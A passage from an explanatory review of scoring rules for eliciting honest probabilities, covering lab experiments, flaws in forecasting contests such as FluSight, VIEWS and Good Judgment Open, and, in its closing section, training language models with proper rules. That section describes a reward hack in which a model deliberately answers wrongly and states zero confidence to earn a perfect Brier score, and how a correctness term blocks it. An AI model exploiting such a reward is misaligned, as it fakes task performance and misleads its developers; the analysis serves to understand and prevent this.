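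The two proper rules also produced different reports, although honest reporting maximized expected pay under both. The average distance from 50% differed more between the Brier and logarithmic groups (6.2 points) than between the Brier and linear groups (3.0 points). With only 16 students in each group, the difference between the Brier and linear groups is smaller than its standard error of about 3.5 points. The evidence that linear pay produces more extreme reports than Brier pay comes mainly from the reports at the limits, where Palfrey and Wang found a significant difference. They also cite a 1989 experiment by Nelson and Bessler with the same result.

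Palfrey and Wang could not explain why reports differed between the two proper rules. They ruled out ordinary risk aversion because it should distort reports about equally under both. A dislike of losses could explain why so few students in the logarithmic group reported probabilities at the limits, since a wrong report of 90% cost them about 4 cents, while the same mistake earned 19 cents under the Brier rule. But the logarithmic group's reports were less extreme across the whole range, which a dislike of losses does not explain.

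Nobody knows what these students believed. The players chose Green about half the time, so a report of 90% was probably a bad forecast, but a student may have sincerely believed it. An experimenter has to know what a person believes to measure misreporting directly.

### Paying with a chance of a prize

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, solved this problem by telling people the probability they were asked to report. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or blue urn, and the screen showed the chance that it had picked red (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%). The participants, students at the University of Pittsburgh, then stated how likely it was that the urn was red. To answer honestly, they only had to copy the number. They made two further guesses in each round after seeing balls drawn from the urn.

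Danz and colleagues paid participants using the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui proposed in 2013. It turns a proper score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, here $8. A participant who reports a probability r of red wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the urn is red and 1 − r² if it is blue, which is 1 minus the Brier loss in each case. As with the lottery contests described earlier, even a risk-averse person should want the highest chance of winning, so the rule removes the usual reason to hedge.

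If the chance of red is 80%, a participant faces these options:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Honest reporting earns participants the most on average, but only by a small margin. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning an $8 prize by one percentage point, which costs 8 cents on average. The experimenters paid for only two of each participant's 30 guesses, so the expected loss from such a mistake was about half a cent. Larger stakes might produce more careful reports, but the stakes were the same in every group, so they can't explain why some groups misreported much more than others.

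### What participants knew about the payment

About 60 people took part in each of five groups. The instructions in all five said that participants could secure "the largest chance of winning the prize by reporting your most-accurate guess". The groups differed in what else they learned:

- The Information group read how the computer decided who won. As participants moved a slider to choose a report, the screen showed the two chances of winning, as in the middle columns of the table above. After each round they saw the chance they had earned.
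- The Calculator group had all of this, plus a tool that worked out the overall chance of winning.
- The No Information group saw no numbers and no description of the rule. Its members knew only that the prize was $8, that honesty gave them the best chance of it, and that they could ask for the details at the end. One of the 60 did.
- The Feedback group began like the No Information group, but after each round it saw the chance of winning that its reports had earned.
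- The Description group read how the computer decided who won but never saw the resulting chances.

Danz and colleagues counted any report that differed from the number on the screen as false. For chances other than 50%, the last column gives the share of all reports that were false and lay between the true number and 50%, or at exactly 50%.

| Group | False, all questions | False when the chance was 50% | False when it was uneven | Uneven, moved towards 50% |
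|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No Information | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% |
| Description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |

Only 15% of participants given full information (the Information group) reported the right number in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the No Information group. Slips in moving the slider do not explain all of these errors. The average false report in the Information group was off by about 17 points, and Danz and colleagues' *Online Appendices* (2022) show that 31% of reports in the Information group and 16% in the No Information group were off by more than 5 points.

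The extra errors mostly pulled reports towards 50%. On average, the Information group's reports lay 22% of the way from the true chance to 50%, so a true chance of 80% was reported as about 73%. The No Information group's reports lay only 3% of the way, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator who saw only the Information group's reports would conclude that these people were underconfident, although they had been shown the correct probability.

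False reports became more common in the Feedback group as participants saw what their reports earned. In the last two rounds, 27.5% of the group's reports on uneven chances moved towards the nearer extreme and only 8.7% towards 50%. Feedback about the payments therefore made people less accurate, but it did not make them hedge in the way the Information group did. Danz and colleagues nevertheless treat the increase in false reports as further evidence of a pull to the centre.

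The Description group is the most relevant one for an organisation deciding whether to keep its rule secret. Its instructions gave the complete rule, in which the computer draws two random numbers from 1 to 100, and a participant wins if the urn is red and her guess is at least as large as at least one of the numbers, or if the urn is blue and her guess is smaller than at least one of them. Anyone good at probability could work out the chances of winning from this, yet the group misreported about as rarely as the group that knew nothing about the rule. Displaying the trade-offs caused the additional misreporting, so an organisation with a proper rule could publish it in words without this effect. Danz and colleagues suspect that few people in the Description group understood the incentives.

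### Choosing among the bare incentives

Economists call a payment scheme incentive compatible if, in theory, people do best by reporting honestly. Danz and colleagues propose that a scheme should also be behaviourally incentive compatible, which means that its incentives move real people towards honesty. At a minimum, they require that information about the incentives makes truthful reports more common, and that most people who choose directly among the incentives pick the option that is best in theory.

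The binarized rule failed the first condition in the experiment just described. To test the second, Danz and colleagues removed the forecasting task and asked 162 people simply to choose from 11 pairs of lottery tickets. Each pair had one red and one blue ticket, with the same chances of winning as one of the reports 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Participants knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% in one question and 30% in another.

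When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 51% of people chose a pair with more equal chances than the best pair, and 20% chose a more lopsided one, so at most 30% chose the best pair. When the red ticket had a 30% chance, the shares were 38% and 19%, so at most 43% chose the best pair. Some of these mistakes reduced expected winnings only slightly, but people who chose a 75% chance on both tickets in the first question lowered their chance of winning by 9 percentage points, a loss of 72 cents in expected winnings.

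### Why seeing the numbers made reports worse

One explanation is that people misread the incentives. If the chance of red is 80%, moving a report from 80% to 70% lowers the chance of winning by 5 points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 points if it is blue. Because red is four times as likely as blue, the change loses 4 points on average and gains only 3. But it looks worthwhile to anyone who compares 5 with 15 and ignores how likely each color is. *Belief Elicitation*, a working paper by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), attributed the false reports to this kind of biased perception.

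When the calculator did that arithmetic for people, false reports on uneven chances fell from 53% to 40%, and they were no longer more likely to go towards the centre than towards the nearer extreme. In the published version, Danz and colleagues estimate that the failure to combine the two chances explains roughly a quarter of the Information group's false reports on uneven chances. They attribute 38% to the task itself, since the No Information group made that many errors anyway, and 37% to something else about the incentives. The estimate of a quarter is probably too low, because it assumes that everyone who had the calculator benefited from it, whereas people who did better on a test of careful reasoning made fewer errors with it.

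Some participants may have understood the trade-off and still preferred the safer report. One, who mostly reported 50%, wrote after the experiment that this gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Ordinary risk aversion cannot justify accepting a lower chance of a single prize, and people who were more risk-averse in a separate test did not misreport more often. But a person might still dislike having good odds with one urn and poor odds with the other, and an arithmetic tool would not change that preference.

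Neither explanation accounts for why the No Information group did so well. Its members may have trusted the statement that honesty paid best, since they had no numbers that seemed to contradict it, or they may have copied the figure on the screen because they had no reason to do anything else. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, because every group that reported probabilities read the statement. The people who chose among lottery tickets did not read it, and they found the best option less often than the Information group reported the right number on uneven chances (47% of the time). This is weak evidence that the statement helps, because choosing a ticket and reporting a probability are different tasks.

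The instructions gave the No Information group a reason not to suspect that the rule rewarded exaggeration. This matters for an organisation with an undisclosed rule because, in the theory of hidden rules, secrecy does harm when forecasters have that suspicion. What the instructions said was also true, and an organisation that secretly used the linear score could not honestly say the same thing. Nobody in the experiment faced a hidden improper rule, and nobody had a rival to beat or a contract to win. The results therefore concern how to explain a proper reward rule. They do not show how people would respond to a hidden selection rule that affected their careers.

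### Beliefs that people have to form themselves

Forecasting usually takes more thought than copying a number from a screen, and people who have to think might ignore the payment numbers or rely on them more. The later guesses in each round, which participants made after seeing one or two balls from the chosen urn, give some evidence on this. When the correct updated probability was moderately far from 50%, the Information group answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% in the No Information group.

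Danz and colleagues also tried the two treatments on beliefs about ability. They repeated a 2007 study by Niederle and Vesterlund in which people add up numbers and choose whether to enter a tournament. At the end, participants stated their chances of ranking first, second, third and fourth in a group of four. Among the 74 people who did not see the payment numbers, men put their chance of ranking first 15 points higher than women did, after allowing for performance. Among the 68 who did see them, the gap was 4 points and could easily have been chance.

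A researcher who ran only the second version would have concluded that men and women were equally confident. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two estimates differ by 11 points with a standard error of about 8. If the effect is real, it could have distorted other findings too. Danz and colleagues reviewed 31 studies that used the binarized rule and found that about 70% gave participants numerical information about the payments.

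### Replications and other tests

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull to the centre, including under additional robustness checks. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it does not show that a new group of people would behave the same way. *Replication* (Lehmann, 2025) tried to test this using predictions about the UK National Lottery, whose odds anyone can calculate. Lehmann planned to recruit 140 people at a conference but recruited only eight, far too few to settle the question.

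The effect extends beyond the binarized rule. Danz and colleagues ran the urn task online with 120 other students and paid them by the ordinary Brier score, in dollars instead of chances of winning a prize. On uneven chances, 39% of reports were false when participants saw the numbers and 26% when they did not. Risk aversion could explain hedging under this rule, but again the more risk-averse participants did not misreport more.

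Hossain and Okui had earlier asked each participant to report under both the binarized rule and the Brier payment, and the binarized rule produced better reports. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result using different participants for each rule. These findings are compatible with those of Danz and colleagues, because the binarized rule can produce better reports than Brier payments and still produce worse reports when people study its numbers than when they do not.

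*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews the wider set of experiments. The researchers separate indirect tests, which look at how people behave within a scheme, from direct tests of how people respond to its incentives alone. They conclude that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage honesty. The data and code for the review draw on four experiments, three of them by other researchers, including the two comparisons of the binarized and Brier rules.

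It remains unclear whether paying for accuracy is worth the trouble. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who compared simply asking people what they thought with several payment schemes that in theory reward honest reports. The complex schemes did not always produce better data. But Danz and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, and others in which proper rules did better than improper ones, as in Palfrey and Wang's experiment.

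Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the numbers, since an incentive is meant to motivate people who know about it. They suggest asking simpler questions with starker differences in payment. An experimenter could ask which outcome a person thinks is more likely and pay only if that outcome occurs, or ask whether the probability is above a threshold that matters for the decision. The first option uses accuracy as the reward rule. It is easy to explain and offers no way to hedge, but, as already described, it reveals little beyond which outcome the person thinks is more likely.

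## Forecasting competitions that used improper or rank-based scores

Danz and colleagues could count false reports because they had shown people the right answer. The record of a real forecasting competition contains the forecasts, the outcomes and the scoring rule, but not what the forecasters believed. Researchers can use it to calculate how much a forecaster could have gained by misreporting and whether a different rule would have changed the ranking, but they cannot tell whether a forecast was honest unless the forecaster says so.

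### FluSight and credit for near misses

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting contest called FluSight since the 2013–14 season. In its early years, teams forecast the percentage of outpatient visits that would be for flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead, the week the flu season would start, and the timing and height of its peak. They gave a probability to each possible week or 0.1-percentage-point bin.

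CDC introduced the logarithmic score in 2014–15 and modified it before the next season, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*. The modified version, the multibin logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the total probability a team gave to the correct bin and its neighbours. In an example from CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a team gives 20% to a season start in week 44, 30% to week 45 and 10% to week 46. If the season starts in week 45, the team scores ln 0.6, or −0.51. Under the ordinary logarithmic score, it would score ln 0.3, or −1.20.

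By 2016–17 the contest counted one week on either side of the correct answer for the timing questions and five bins on either side for the percentages. Supporters argued that this was the accuracy that mattered in practice. The wider range also made the scores less sensitive to the CDC's later corrections of its data, which can move the correct answer into another bin.

Counting the neighbours makes the score improper. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, gives the example of a forecaster who is sure that flu will peak in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks the three equally likely. She can report that belief or claim to be certain of week 4:

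| Peak week | Score for the honest report | Score for certainty about week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.41 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Average | −0.27 | 0 |

The false report does at least as well in every case she considers possible.

In another of Bracher's examples, the report with the highest expected score rules out the outcome that the forecaster thinks most likely. She believes the peak has a 60% chance of coming in week 2, 20% in week 3, 12.5% in week 4, 5% in week 5 and 2.5% in week 6. Her best report puts about 91% on week 3, 9% on week 5 and nothing on week 2. Probability on week 3 counts in full if the peak comes in week 2 or week 4, while probability on week 2 doesn't count if the peak comes in week 4. The misreport raises her expected score from −0.42 to −0.26, but a hospital that took it literally would conclude that the peak could not come in week 2.

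Bracher explains the general pattern by rewriting the multibin score as the ordinary logarithmic score of a blurred forecast, plus a constant. The blurred forecast replaces each week's probability with the average for that week and its two neighbours. Because the ordinary score is strictly proper, the forecaster wants the blurred forecast to match her belief as closely as possible, so she has to submit a forecast sharper than her belief.

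To see what this was worth in practice, Bracher took the national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory, a consistently strong team, had submitted in 2016–17. He treated each one as the team's honest belief and calculated the report with the highest expected multibin score, without using the outcomes. These were the average scores over the season:

| Target | Original forecasts | Optimized forecasts |
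|---|---|---|
| Illness one week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Start of season | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Height of peak | −0.62 | −0.59 |

All seven scores improved, although the optimized forecasts contained no new information. For forecasts of illness one week ahead, the gain was equivalent to raising the typical probability on and around the correct bin from 74% to 83%. Once optimized, these forecasts were rows of spikes separated by gaps, which Bracher thought unlikely to be useful to public health experts.

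The reanalysis covers one team and one season, and it shows only that the gain was available. Bracher strongly doubted that anyone had consciously gamed the score, but he thought teams could do so unintentionally, because they often tune their models to do well on the contest's measure in past seasons. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (2018) describes one competing team's system, which had some protection against this. The team combined several forecasts and chose the weights by the ordinary logarithmic score, partly because it is proper, even though CDC would rank the result by the multibin score.

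Bracher also raised the problem in a letter, *On the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions* (2019). The organisers and their co-authors replied that the multibin score was easier for health officials to interpret. They confirmed that nobody had manipulated the forecasts in their original study in the way Bracher described. They also rescored the models with the ordinary logarithmic score and found no substantial change in the models' relative performance.

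This comparison is good evidence that the multibin score picked out roughly the right models from forecasts that nobody had adjusted. It provides little evidence about the incentive to adjust forecasts, because it cannot show what teams would have submitted if they had known about the trick and wanted to use it.

### What CDC did next

Starting with the 2019–20 season, CDC went back to counting only the correct bin, and *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's work and the reply. The score still had a floor of −10, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, however small the probability a forecast gave to what happened. A team that thinks a bin has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance can expect a slightly better score by giving it zero. The gain is at most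 about 0.00005 points per bin, so this flaw hardly matters.

CDC held no contest in 2020–21, when there was little flu. When FluSight resumed in 2021–22, it asked for forecasts of weekly hospital admissions, and *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* judged the teams mainly by the weighted interval score. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a logarithmic score for seasons up to 2019–20 and the interval score from 2021–22.

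Under the interval score, teams state ranges instead of a probability for every bin. The loss for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If a team's range is 1,000 to 2,000 admissions and 2,100 patients arrive, the loss is 1,000 + 10 × 100 = 2,000. Raising the upper limit by one patient always adds 1 to the loss, but removes 10 whenever admissions exceed the limit. A team therefore lowers its expected loss by raising the limit until the chance of exceeding it falls to 10%, which is where the top of an 80% range belongs. The weighted interval score combines the losses for several ranges with the error of the team's middle estimate.

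This score penalises a near miss less than a distant one, so it keeps much of the multibin score's leniency but does not reward false reports. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021), whose co-authors include Bracher and the lead author on the organisers' reply, compares the interval score with the logarithmic and multibin scores on 26 models from the 2016–17 contest.

CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* correctly calls the weighted interval score proper, but that property applies to the score's arithmetic mean. CDC instead used geometric means to compare each team with a simple baseline, and these give extra weight to the smallest losses. A team that cared only about its rank could therefore gain by making its ranges too narrow.

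### VIEWS and forecasts of no change

FluSight's organisers changed a score that had rewarded overconfidence. The Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), a project that forecasts political violence, ran a contest on armed conflict. One of its scores was also meant to be practical, but it had the opposite effect and favoured forecasts close to zero. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) reports that 15 international teams took part.

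The teams forecast changes in monthly deaths from state-based violence in Africa. Each forecast was a single number on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no change, 0.69 means deaths double and −0.69 means they halve. VIEWS had announced that it would use squared error. In the evaluation it applied 13 measures, including a new one, TADDA, which was meant to reward forecasts for getting the direction of change right as well as its size.

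TADDA is the absolute error plus a penalty that applies when the forecast and the outcome lie on opposite sides of a band of about 5% around no change. The penalty is the distance from the forecast to the edge of the band, so it grows with the size of the change forecast in the wrong direction. A forecast inside the band never receives the penalty.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that deaths will double and a 40% chance that they will halve. These are her expected losses:

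| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.480 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 5% rise | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| 15% rise (the mean) | 0.461 | 0.665 | 0.702 |
| Doubling (the median) | 0.769 | 0.555 | 0.813 |

The forecaster's belief stays the same, but her best forecast depends on the measure. Under TADDA, her best forecast is a 5% rise, which she is certain will not happen. Forecasting no change also scores better under TADDA than forecasting the mean, which is the best forecast under squared error, a measure VIEWS had announced.

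Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) derive the general rule in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*. TADDA gives a forecaster a reason to forecast above the band only if she is more than 50% sure that deaths will rise by more than 5%. The required confidence increases towards two thirds as a fall becomes more likely. Even when she is more confident than that, her best forecast is usually closer to zero than her median.

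In the contest, a model that always predicted no change had a better TADDA score than every model the teams submitted. The independent scoring committee noticed this and relied mainly on squared error, because it did not want to favour models whose predictions were nearly constant.

Bracher and colleagues then showed how much a forecaster could gain by adapting to the measure. Their simple model treated the death tolls of the last nine months as nine equally likely outcomes. From the same nine outcomes they calculated one forecast suited to squared error and another suited to TADDA, and tested both on 2017–2019. They compared them with the VIEWS ensemble, a combination of models built for squared error:

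| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, suited to squared error | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Simple model, suited to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| VIEWS ensemble | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

Adapting the forecast to TADDA improved its TADDA score by about 5%, enough to beat the no-change model, but raised its squared error by 15%. The no-change model was hard to beat partly because deaths did not change in 72% of cases. Of the forecasts adapted to TADDA, 79% were exactly zero, compared with 64% of those adapted to squared error.

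There is no sign that any team exploited TADDA, and most had built their models to do well on squared error. The danger was that the committee would select badly. If it had used TADDA to choose, it would have picked a model that never warns of any change over models that forecast well on the measure the teams had been told about.

Applying many measures at once didn't solve the problem. Bracher and colleagues argue that several measures can give a fuller picture of performance if they all have the same best forecast, such as the mean. Otherwise, a team that wants to do well on all of them has no single forecast to aim for. The forecaster in the 60% example would have this problem if VIEWS counted all three columns. Bracher and colleagues suggest scoring the predicted size of the change by squared or absolute error, and asking separately for the probability of a rise, scored by the Brier rule.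 Another of their suggestions is to collect whole probability distributions, so that nobody has to decide which single number to report. VIEWS asked for distributions in its 2023/24 challenge.

### Good Judgment Open and questions that close early

The FluSight and VIEWS scores were visibly unusual. Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can forecast world events, used the Brier score but averaged it over time in a flawed way. The site matters for selection because Good Judgment, the company behind it, recruits the people it calls Superforecasters from the site's top 2% of forecasters.

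A question on the site can stay open for months, and forecasters can update their probabilities every day. The site averages a forecaster's Brier loss over the days on which she had a forecast, then multiplies the result by the fraction of the question's open days that those days made up. If the event happens early, the question closes early and has fewer open days. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that this makes the score improper.

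Their example is a one-year question about an event that has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week and otherwise will not happen at all. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and zero after that. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole question, and her loss is (1 − r)². If it does not, they are only two weeks out of 52, and her loss is (2/52)r². Her expected loss is therefore

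0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9(2/52)r²,

which is lowest when r is 0.74. By reporting 74% when she believes 10%, she cuts her expected loss from 0.081 to 0.026.

More generally, let p be her belief and f the early period as a fraction of the full period. Her best report is

r = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The shorter the early period, the greater the exaggeration. If she believes the probability is 1% and the early period is one day out of two years, she should report 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, but their formula gives 88%.) The problem arises only if closing the question early would reveal the answer. Many questions on such sites are like this, such as whether a leader will leave office or a deal will be announced by some date.

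Dividing by the question's planned length instead of its actual length fixes this. Two weeks then count as 2/52 whether or not the event happens, and the forecaster does best by reporting 10%. The drawback is that questions that close early are worth fewer points. Metaculus, another forecasting site, already scored questions this way, and new users asked about it so often that the site added an explanation to its help page.

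Sempere and Lawsen looked for signs of the distortion in a question about whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office before 23 April 2021. The consensus probability was very high at first, as the flawed score would encourage. A forecast based only on his 2,346 days in office would have started at about 7%. But the question opened in October 2020, during mass protests demanding his resignation, so many people may honestly have thought he was likely to leave. The forecasts are consistent with both explanations, and Sempere and Lawsen did not believe that forecasters were deliberately distorting their probabilities.

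They did find one open admission of a related motive on CSET-Foretell, which ran on the same software. A forecaster in the top 1%, answering a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook before 2025, commented that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, while a "no" would probably come only years later, when "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". He therefore had a reason to overstate the chance of a lawsuit, even under a nominally proper score.

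When Sempere and Lawsen contacted Good Judgment, the company said it already knew about the flaw. It had pointed out the flaw during an earlier forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but other participants had voted not to correct it. The company used a proper rule on the platform where its Superforecasters work, but the public site from which it selected them still used an improper score.

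The flaw also casts some doubt on a finding from that tournament. Good Judgment's team won partly by "extremizing", or moving the crowd's average forecast closer to 0 or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen show that the flawed score can reward this even when the original forecast is correct. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, and can happen only at the midpoint of the question, reporting 75% during the first half has an expected loss of 0.150, compared with 0.168 for reporting 60%. But they estimate that the effect on the tournament was small, because Good Judgment reported that its best forecasters had been 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team.

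### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

Forecasters on these sites can also gain by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose a site ranks people by their average Brier loss and a forecaster's average is 0.16. A question with a true probability between 20% and 80% has an expected loss above 0.16 even if she knows that probability exactly, so she protects her average by skipping it. Every forecast she makes can be honest, but the site gets no forecast from her on the questions where the outcome is most uncertain.

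A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, responded to this criticism in a comment on an earlier post by Lawsen and Sempere. He explained that the company's sites typically add up each person's advantage over the crowd instead of averaging raw losses. Forecasters therefore get zero for a question they skip and have a reason to answer when they can improve on the crowd. He also said getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem than their choice of questions.

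Copying the crowd earns nothing, as the developer thought, if the site compares a forecaster's loss with the loss of the average forecast. If the site instead uses the average of the other forecasters' losses, it can reward copying. Suppose two other people forecast 60% and 80%, and a newcomer copies their average of 70%. If the event happens, her Brier loss is 0.09 and theirs average 0.10. If it does not, hers is 0.49 and theirs average 0.50. She gains 0.01 either way without knowing anything about the question.

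He agreed that prizes for the top few forecasters were a real problem and worried that the company was creating perverse incentives. The company had tried awarding prizes by lottery, with better odds for better scores, and he thought this had helped somewhat.

### A Kaggle winner who modelled his rivals

The clearest documented case of strategic forecasting comes from a contest with a strictly proper score. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, runs one every year on the US men's college basketball tournament. In 2017 contestants gave a probability for every possible pairing of the 68 teams, and Kaggle ranked them by logarithmic loss and awarded prizes to the top five. The tournament has only 67 games, so a few upsets can decide the ranking.

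The winner was Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, who beat more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' submissions, then searched for the entry with "the highest chance of finishing with a prize". To find it, he simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times.

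In an interview excerpted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he estimated that submitting his model's probabilities for the games unchanged would have given him a 15% chance of finishing in the top five, and that his optimized submission raised this to 25%. Some of the increase may have come from hedging across two entries, which the rules allowed, so the difference of ten percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of misreporting.

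His estimates also depend on his model of the other contestants, which he had fitted to entries from 2015. He later found that more people had done well in 2017 than the model predicted, but that the fifth-placed entry's loss closely matched the prediction. Fifth place was the cutoff for a prize, so the estimates are plausible. They also suggest that his knowledge of basketball contributed more than his strategy, because a contestant picked at random would have had only about a 1% chance of finishing in the top five.

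Sempere and Lawsen isolated the effect of distortion by simulating a five-question tournament in which one forecaster knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 others. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly and 17.3% when she distorted two of her five forecasts. The benefit of distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared once the tournament had about ten questions.

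At least one contestant saw the advantage before Landgraf. A team that came 79th out of 341 in the 2015 contest later advised others to gamble more by adjusting their predictions for a few games by hand. It said that most of the teams at both the top and the bottom had done this. Anyone who studied only the winners would therefore overestimate how well the tactic works.

Kaggle awarded Landgraf first place and published the interview about his method. Witkowski and colleagues consider his behaviour rational but see two drawbacks for an organiser who wants accurate forecasts. The winning entry is designed to win prizes rather than to be accurate, and contestants spend time predicting one another instead of the events. They add that recruiters use Kaggle's rankings to find people to hire. An employer who wanted good probabilities might still want to hire Landgraf, but would have learned more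 about his judgment from the forecast he estimated had a 15% chance of a prize than from the one he submitted.

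## Training language models with proper rules and judging them by other measures

Landgraf had to search for the basketball entry most likely to win a prize. Reinforcement learning automates this search. A developer has a language model produce many responses, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. If a useless kind of response scores well, training can find it by trial and error.

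Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward treats a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike, and that models trained on it tend to become overconfident. Researchers have therefore asked models to state a probability as well, and rewarded that probability with a strictly proper rule. They then often compare the trained models by measures other than the training rule, such as accuracy and calibration error.

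### How a score becomes a training signal

The experiments described here use versions of group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question several times, and each response's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model is forecasting events and the score is the negative Brier loss. One event alone gives a misleading signal, because if it happens, the highest forecast in the group always has the largest advantage. The incentive to be honest appears only over many similar questions. Suppose events of some kind happen 25% of the time, and the model's four responses are always 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. These are the average advantages, with and without a common extra step that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

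| Forecast | Average advantage | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | +0.51 |
| 20% | +0.01 | +0.37 |
| 30% | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| 40% | −0.01 | −0.80 |

Training favours the two forecasts closest to 25% without the division but favours 10% with it, although the score is the Brier score in both cases. The division gives too little weight to events that happen, because the four losses are further apart when the event happens (0.36 to 0.81) than when it doesn't (0.01 to 0.16). A detail of the training procedure can therefore lead training to favour the wrong forecast even when the scoring rule is proper.

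Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, left out the division to preserve the incentives of their scoring rules. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, left it out because it biases stated confidence. Damani and colleagues also left it out.

### Wrong answers with zero confidence

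When a language model answers a question and then states its confidence, it is forecasting whether its own answer is correct. Unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot control the rain, the model can make sure its answer is wrong. If it answers with gibberish and states 0% confidence, its Brier loss is zero, which is the best possible score.

An honest attempt with a probability p of being right has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), or 0.24 when p is 0.6. An ordinary forecaster cannot avoid that loss, but the model can by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero probability that it is right.

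Damani and colleagues block this by adding a point for a correct answer. With q for the stated confidence, and y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, their reward is

y − (q − y)².

A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², which is never below 0, and a wrong answer earns −q², which is never above 0. The expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right, and the second is zero only when the stated confidence equals p. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberate failure earns 0.

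The protection depends on the scoring rule and on its weight. The table gives the expected reward for an honest statement of confidence under four rewards:

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness plus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
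| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under Brier alone, a deliberate failure scores higher than any attempt that is not certain to succeed. When the Brier loss is doubled, it scores higher than any attempt with less than a 50% chance of being right, and with the logarithmic score, any attempt with less than about a 65% chance. Only the second reward in the table always increases with the chance of being right.

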